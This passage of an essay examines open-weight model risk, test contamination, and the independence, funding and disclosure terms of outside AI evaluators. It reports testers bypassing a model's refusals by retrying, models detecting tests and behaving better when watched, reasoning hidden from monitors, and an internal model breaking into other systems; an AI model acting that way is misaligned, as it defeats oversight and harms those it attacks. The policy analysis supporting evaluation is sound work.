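If a chatbot explains something that is already in every biology textbook, releasing its weights adds little danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose measuring marginal risk, which is the danger that open models add to that from closed models and existing tools such as web search. Their test has six steps:

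1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to fake sexual images made without consent and to finding security holes in software. They judged the marginal risk from the images considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image generators required no such skill and ran on an ordinary laptop, and people had already used them to harm real victims. They rated the marginal risk low for finding security holes, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use AI too, and the researchers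 knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increased it.

The test doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It can also mislead developers who apply it to one release at a time. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that small increases in risk can compound. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the best open model before it, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still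 don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

### What open-weight models can do

The low rating for software security is out of date. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open and closed models on hacking tests. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

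The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results are weaker evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. The models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and they got past this by retrying a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though Opus got further.

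The British and American government institutes later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection.

AISI argues that the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models gives defenders a short time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A new open-weight model hardly shortens that time if it is weaker than existing ones, but could eliminate it if it matches the best closed model.

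Thinking Machines, an American AI company, relied on this distinction when it released its Inkling models in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions were no more dangerous than open models that people could already download. The company concluded that release would probably add no material risk, but said it would need a different approach as its models came closer to the frontier. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss, and its *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even the deliberately dangerous version did worse than the closed model o3.

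Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because models trained on filtered data resist later tampering much better than models repaired after training. Making a trained model "unlearn" something is a far weaker defence, and researchers have undone it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. But filtering cannot stop a user from giving the model the missing information, for instance through a search tool.

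### Alternatives to releasing weights

Seger and colleagues think open-source publication has been good for most software and most AI so far, but that some future models will be too dangerous to release, at least at first. They suggest other ways to let outsiders study such models.

| Alternative | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The company offers increasingly powerful versions through its own servers and studies misuse before each step | Rivals may win customers during the delay |
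| Gated download | Vetted researchers receive a copy of the weights | Any recipient could leak them |
| Research API | Trusted researchers fine-tune and study the model on the company's servers, with more freedom than customers have | The company can limit the experiments |
| Auditors and red teams | Selected experts test the model, or attack its safeguards, before release | The company may choose friendly experts |
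| Safety bounties | Anyone can earn a reward for reporting a new kind of failure | Most participants see only the model's outputs |

None of these is a complete substitute. OpenAI held an early bounty contest for ChatGPT with $20,000 in prizes and received more than 1,500 entries, but few described problems that its own testers had missed. Gated downloads are hard to police. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread beyond the researchers Meta had approved.

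Staged release can also end with publication of the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Audrey Tang's proposal for delayed release would postpone publication until agreed conditions were met. Until the weights are published, researchers need the company's permission for much of their work, a dependence that supporters of full openness want to avoid.

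### Trade secrets and evidence of risk

A company's rivals want to know how it built its model. In American and European law, information is generally a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is not widely known and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A method of selecting training data can qualify, and so can a list of failed experiments, since a rival could save money by not repeating them. Publishing this information ends its trade secret protection, but showing it to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement usually does not, so companies have a legal reason to share it with chosen reviewers rather than publish it.

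A fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company discovers a training method that lets its model solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. Rivals would pay a lot for the method, and a safety reviewer would also want to know about it, because a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would miss much of what the model was doing.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares what developers may want to hide with what evaluators may need. The two lists overlap heavily, and both include the model's internal activity, its architecture, its training methods and data, and the version without safeguards.

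Companies may have other motives for secrecy. They may hide training data to protect themselves from copyright claims, or obscure a model's version so that they can show evaluators one model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that companies could identify each version with an arbitrary code, so that evaluators would know which version they had tested without rivals learning anything from the code. Companies could also share a model's word probabilities. An outsider can use them to work out some details of the architecture, but a contract could forbid that.

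A disclosure that harms the company does not always harm the public. Almost everyone benefits if rivals copy a better way to detect dangerous behaviour, but if they copy a way to build stronger models faster, they may increase the danger that the disclosure was meant to reduce. Anthropic gave a reason like this for redacting much of METR's evidence about automated AI research. When a company marks a redaction only as "commercially sensitive", readers cannot tell whether it fears a loss to itself or to the public.

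### Contamination and held-out questions

Publishing a test makes it more likely to end up in training data, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. Some test makers therefore include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that helps people find the test in a training set. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

To measure contamination, a test maker can keep some questions private as a held-out set. Suppose she writes 200 questions, publishes 100 chosen at random and keeps the rest. A new model then scores 80% on the public questions and 62% on the private ones. Its true ability is probably closer to 62%, and the 18-point gap is an estimate of how much it gained from contamination. The standard error of the gap is:

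*√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.063*

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 30 points. The test maker can be fairly sure that something other than chance raised the public score, but she can't be sure by how much. She could also test an older model that was trained before she published anything. If it scored 65% on the public questions and 62% on the private ones, the public questions may be slightly easier, which would account for about 3 of the 18 points.

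A test can be contaminated even if a model scores about the same on its public and withheld questions. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, training on half the questions also raised the score on the other half, so comparing the two halves would have missed part of the inflation. The Canadian government's AI safety institute warns in guidance published by ISED that developers can use public questions to generate similar ones for training, so test makers may have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to make much difference.

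### Models that recognise a test

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. If a model recognises a safety test, it can also look better behaved than it is. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some Volkswagens had software that detected an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. The cars controlled their pollution properly during the test but less well on the road. Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software if it had known less about the test.

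An AI company usually knows when evaluators are using its model, so it could cheat without a way to detect tests. A model may also behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Publishing tests could make this worse. If a model's training data included many published tests in which an AI finds evidence of fraud in a company's emails, the model might learn to treat such emails as a sign of a test.

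Keeping test questions private only partly prevents a model from recognising a test, because new scenarios may resemble published ones. Comparing results on public and private questions would not reveal the problem, since a model that recognised both as tests would behave equally well on both. Evaluators could compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use, but for a closed model the company usually controls those records.

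### What to withhold, from whom and for how long

The Canadian institute recommends as much openness as possible, combined with what it calls selective disclosure. Evaluators would not publish dangerous information, techniques for defeating safeguards, or questions that might leak into training data. They would then decide what each audience needs. After testing whether a chatbot helps with cyberattacks, for example, they could publish the scores, a description of how they made and checked the tasks, and a few invented samples. A government institute could see the real tasks, and the developer could see the successful attacks so it could fix the weaknesses.

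This arrangement withholds the details that would most help attackers but still discloses the result. Its weakness is that the public has to trust the people who see the withheld details. Asking for that trust is reasonable when the details are a recipe for a nerve agent, but less so when they are only embarrassing.

**Time-limited redaction** would require the company to publish a withheld passage on a set date or after a set event, such as the repair of a flaw. Security researchers do something similar when they give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. Anderson thought little might get done without the threat of publication, though he once gave a company nine months and it spent the time arguing about which department was to blame.

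A time limit on secrecy suits information that becomes less sensitive. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on hacking within months, so some technical secrets probably lose their value quickly. However, a rival can match a result without learning the method. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, so a time limit does not suit them. Time limits also work badly for flaws in open-weight models, because some people will still be using the unrepaired version when the details are published.

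Private test sets protect against contamination but give up much of the benefit of outside review. Researchers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench and the wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because they could read them. An independent reviewer has to check the questions in a private test, and the owner can publish old questions after replacing them.

Even unpublished test questions may not stay private, because an evaluator testing a closed model normally sends them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set. Some developers offer not to store customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

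**Mutual privacy** would protect the developer's secrets and the evaluator's questions at the same time. Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let *P_M* be what the model's owner wants to hide and *R_E* what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P_E* be what the evaluator wants to hide and *R_M* what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

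*P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅*

For example, an evaluator needs access to a model without safeguards, and the developer wants to protect that model. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules. The easiest way to check is to watch her work, but that would reveal her questions to the developer.

One solution is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might reduce the need for trust, but so far researchers have mostly used it to protect developers. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method that could prove a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions.

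The third option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip like the one in Tang's scheme. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and the enclave would release only the agreed results. An early demonstration could run only simple benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. If the enclave released only a score, neither side could check the answers to find badly worded questions or correct answers marked wrong.

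Secrecy about test methods can also make evaluations worse. After an early review by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they would rather tell evaluators more about the model than show developers the test, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

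## Whether reviewers can be independent and free to publish

AI companies usually choose the evaluators who see their secrets, and most of these evaluators have agreed to let the company cut some of what they write. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators independence. By October the two companies were negotiating what that independence would mean in a contract.

### What the companies asked for

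Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

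The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators working in their offices might take what they learned to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an engineer is less likely to admit that her team skipped a safety check if a colleague from another department is listening, and an evaluator who can work at only one company at a time has more to lose by offending it.

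Some evaluators already take precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But a company can't easily check that METR follows these rules, which may be why it wants its own employees present.

Another person told Reuters that the overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions. Better security would not end those arguments, because they are about what evaluators choose to publish.

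Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. This may prevent honest mistakes, but it also lets Anthropic block a report, and new evaluators have the least public standing to complain. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

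Accounts of the Reuters story differ on whether evaluators can publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan writes that a contract Reuters saw allows this, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that some contracts forbid it. Radar Digital is more likely to be right, because the published terms for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all give the company some power over confidential details.

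### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of what each will do, and Transluce published its own terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and conversations with some researchers |
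| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training, to help OpenAI find and fix problems | The models' internals, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later its monitoring | Checkpoints, monitoring records, and transcripts from training and tests in that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |

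METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the one training run. If the most worrying behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR would not see it. METR's second assessment, which covered the monitoring, was based on a preliminary agreement.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

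A further, more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found that an internal model routinely deceived its users, it could not tell the public. The restriction covers the kind of model that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some of the people who oversee the company would know.

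Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo's terms for conversations with employees are stricter. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. This protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of facts that exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, which gives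 OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, and it is further from the product teams than the executives are, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

OpenAI also has protocols for conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and "responsible disclosure periods". The disclosure periods reflect the principles it issued in September, which included time to fix problems before findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

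### How the terms compare with Altman's promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She valued interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if she knows or suspects that it exists, and a newcomer would often learn of it from a conversation between engineers.

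OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees beyond those the company has already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This statement and Von Arx's criticism can both be true, because evaluators can have deep access to one part of a company and no access to others.

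Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the claim about the accord was plausible, but feared that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. OpenAI is now working with independent evaluators, as called for in the accord, but it has not yet provided what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

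The promises about publication have fared somewhat better. The terms for Apollo and Transluce do not let OpenAI rewrite a conclusion it dislikes. But OpenAI does have power over the evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's October assessment, so readers have to trust the evaluator on what they would most like to check.

### How a company can influence its reviewers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. The 19-page standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman compared its rules with those of medical and scientific journals and found large gaps. How much the gaps matter depends on how a company might influence a reviewer.

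A company can choose evaluators it expects to be friendly and decide what they study. OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work in its offices, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. All four November agreements concern the alignment and monitoring of models. Transluce also studies child safety, but its work at OpenAI will not cover that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. AEF-1 says the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, but a company can follow that rule and still pick the evaluator and topic that suit it best.

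Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had said, when it announced the arrangement, that evaluation should not work this way. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies they assess but accept free computing, such as the credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Credits create a weaker dependence than a fee because they cannot pay salaries, but METR could hardly have analysed so many transcripts without them. AEF-1's rule against financial control would apply to an evaluator that could not survive without one client, but it is less clear whether it would apply to one that merely wanted to keep a good client.

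An evaluator that takes no money from companies still depends on them for future access. METR wrote in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that its staff were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, though it stands by its conclusions.

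This is the best-documented case of the problem, and it happened without OpenAI having to threaten anyone. METR had a public-spirited reason to be tactful, because fewer investigations would leave everyone less informed. But readers cannot tell how much harsher the report would otherwise have been. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this kind of influence, and no disclosure form could easily do so, because almost every evaluator would have to declare that it hoped to be invited back.

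AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures for the assessment, one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in October was discussing a job with the company. The team could still answer "No", because that person did not work there yet. METR disclosed the job talks even though this question did not require it, but a less careful evaluator could have answered "No" and left them out.

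Organisations can face the same temptation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the potential buyer.

Companies do not always limit redactions to intellectual property. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and OpenAI had a similar power over the Hugging Face report. The usual safeguard is a right to tell readers that something is missing. This works well if the company cuts one detail of a training method, but badly if the gap is itself too sensitive to describe. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to explain without revealing what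 Anthropic had asked it to remove.

**Retaliation.** The September letter on embedded evaluators asks companies not to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings. A company can also discourage people from giving evaluators information, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge.

### The OpenAI dismissals

By October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. To the company, this was a breach of confidentiality, which most employers would take seriously. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the dismissals showed the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, and so approaches such cases from the employees' side.

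Both views could be correct. A researcher can break her contract by telling METR something it needed to know to judge a risk. The content of the information matters most. A description of a valuable training method would support OpenAI's view, while evidence that the company had misled its evaluators would support Koch's. Outsiders cannot decide between the two views without knowing what the researchers shared, and the company has an obvious reason not to publish information it considers confidential.

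Whatever the facts, other employees now know that they can lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator. The November agreements do little to reassure them. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may prevent accidental leaks, but it also means that an employee who wants to report her own manager cannot speak to Apollo in confidence. Evaluators would most want to meet people like her. Von Arx's complaint about interviews is therefore partly about retaliation, because evaluators learn little from people who are afraid to talk.

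An approved list of evaluators whom employees could contact privately would be better. Employees could tell an evaluator anything relevant to safety, and the evaluator would be bound not to publish trade secrets. OpenAI would then have to trust the evaluator to be discreet, as companies trust financial auditors.

### Bak-Coleman's case against the evaluators

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators look independent when they are not. He gives an invented example. A man helps to found an AI company with money from his father, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation group that his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

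The word "specific" matters because AEF-1 also requires evaluators, in general terms, to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An honest evaluator would presumably mention the job offer and the family connection under that requirement. But people write detailed checklists so that disclosure doesn't depend on each evaluator's idea of what is relevant.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months, whereas AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment. In another case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and was credited on its GPT-4o system card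 later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. There is no evidence that either man was biased. Former employees may even be harsher critics, and they know where to look for problems, but readers could still reasonably want to be told about these past ties.

AEF-1 also treats competitors more leniently than Bak-Coleman would like. It bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now examining OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not rule out the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart doctors have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join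 the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects to where the evaluators come from. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* traces links between AI companies, evaluation groups and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, the head of the evaluation group Guidelight previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Pooled funds such as Longview's also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell's evaluators had similar ties to the oil industry.

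Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less if METR published all the details? His evidence shows that the ties are extensive, but not that they have softened a particular finding, and METR has published severe criticism of companies, as in its review of Anthropic's August risk report. He would answer that the public's trust depends on the structure as well as on individual conduct. That is a fair point, but part of the problem is that few researchers know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build them.

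The evaluators' direct reply to Bak-Coleman was brief. After his first post, some people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1, which led him to write the second. The evaluators' published policies answer him more fully. METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction, and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. This prevents company money from reaching METR in the most obvious way. But the donation rule mentions employees and not investors, so it does not address Bak-Coleman's complaint that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

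The evaluators also largely wrote their own rules. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Critics like Bak-Coleman would trust a standard more if it came from a body with no evaluators among its leaders, although the people writing it would also need to understand the work.

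### Who should pay

Evaluators need salaries, and each source of funding brings a different risk. Financial auditing shows the risk of the simplest arrangement, in which a company pays its own reviewer. Koivula and Tlaie note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that, according to research on auditors, such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

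Philanthropy avoids this problem and currently pays for most of METR's work. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. But donations are unpredictable, and Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small to support assessments of the whole industry. A donor can also lose interest or have investments to protect.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. At the time they wrote, the top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to pay assessors that the non-profit chose.

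If one company provides all of an evaluator's $10 million income, a harsh report could cost the evaluator all of it. If five companies contribute equally to a fund instead, and one withdraws over a harsh report, the evaluator might lose $2 million. Pooling makes the threat much weaker but doesn't eliminate it, and all five companies might object to an evaluator that was hard on everyone. Making contributions compulsory would remove most of the remaining threat.

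The fund would also rotate assessors so that none became too attached to one company. Rotation could slow the search for faults, because people find them faster in systems they know. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which is practical because its members have the money, but would also let those companies shape the rules at the beginning, when they matter most. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* suggests a clearinghouse that would provide accreditation as well as funding. A list of accredited evaluators would make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified one and advertise the result.

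Public money is the third option. METR already receives some from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A company cannot cancel these payments when it dislikes a report. But governments have their own interests. They may want AI companies to invest in their country, or may use the models themselves, and a new government can cut the budget. An evaluator is probably safer with several kinds of funder than with only one.

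None of these arrangements would have changed what METR wrote in its footnote, because METR took no fee from OpenAI and its concern was whether companies would give it access again. A pooled fund could help if companies had to admit whichever assessor it sent. As long as companies can refuse, even an evaluator with secure funding has a reason to avoid offending them.

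## Whether disclosure lasts without legal duties

A company that chooses to publish its safety rules or let evaluators into its offices can stop doing so, for instance when rivals publish less or a report proves embarrassing. Several companies have already cut back on what they disclose, and governments have begun to make some disclosure compulsory.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses how much computing it used in the final training run and whether it publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat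 its risk tests.

Seven companies wrote reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into dealing with the Index.

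The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about how they built their models:

| Subject | Indicators | Average points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went into the model, such as data and computing | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model itself, including its tests and release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
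| How people use the model, and the company's policies for that use | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Mistral and Midjourney scored zero for disclosing what went into their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of 34 points. Most companies also withheld information about how much people use their models and how this affects the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not judge how much the overlap had inflated the results.

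The fall from 58 to 40.69 exaggerates the decline. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the scores of the four companies that were new to the Index: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been:

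*(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49*

The other nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by only about 6 points, and the stricter indicators may explain some of that drop.

Individual companies provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, its energy use and its carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

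All five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than someone using a free chatbot would.

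Companies that release their weights scored higher on average, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, averaged only 30. This supports Ai2's argument that publishing weights alone reveals little about how a developer built a model.

### Vague promises and late documents

The Index mostly records whether a company discloses something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the commitments in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve greatly by copying one another.

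Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks defined thresholds with words such as "severe" but gave no way to measure severity. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which lets them do nothing without breaking a promise. Several judged their risk relative to their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, others would have an excuse to follow. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

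Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria are demanding for a young industry. They also assessed what companies wrote rather than what the companies did. A company may take precautions it never promised, though outsiders can hold it only to the promises it made.

Companies have also released important models without the usual documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Users had to decide whether to rely on these models before they could read about the risks. A model used only inside a company may never get a system card.

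### What California, New York and the EU require

Three laws now require some of this disclosure from the largest developers. Under one of them, California's SB 53, covered developers must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the model's release.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
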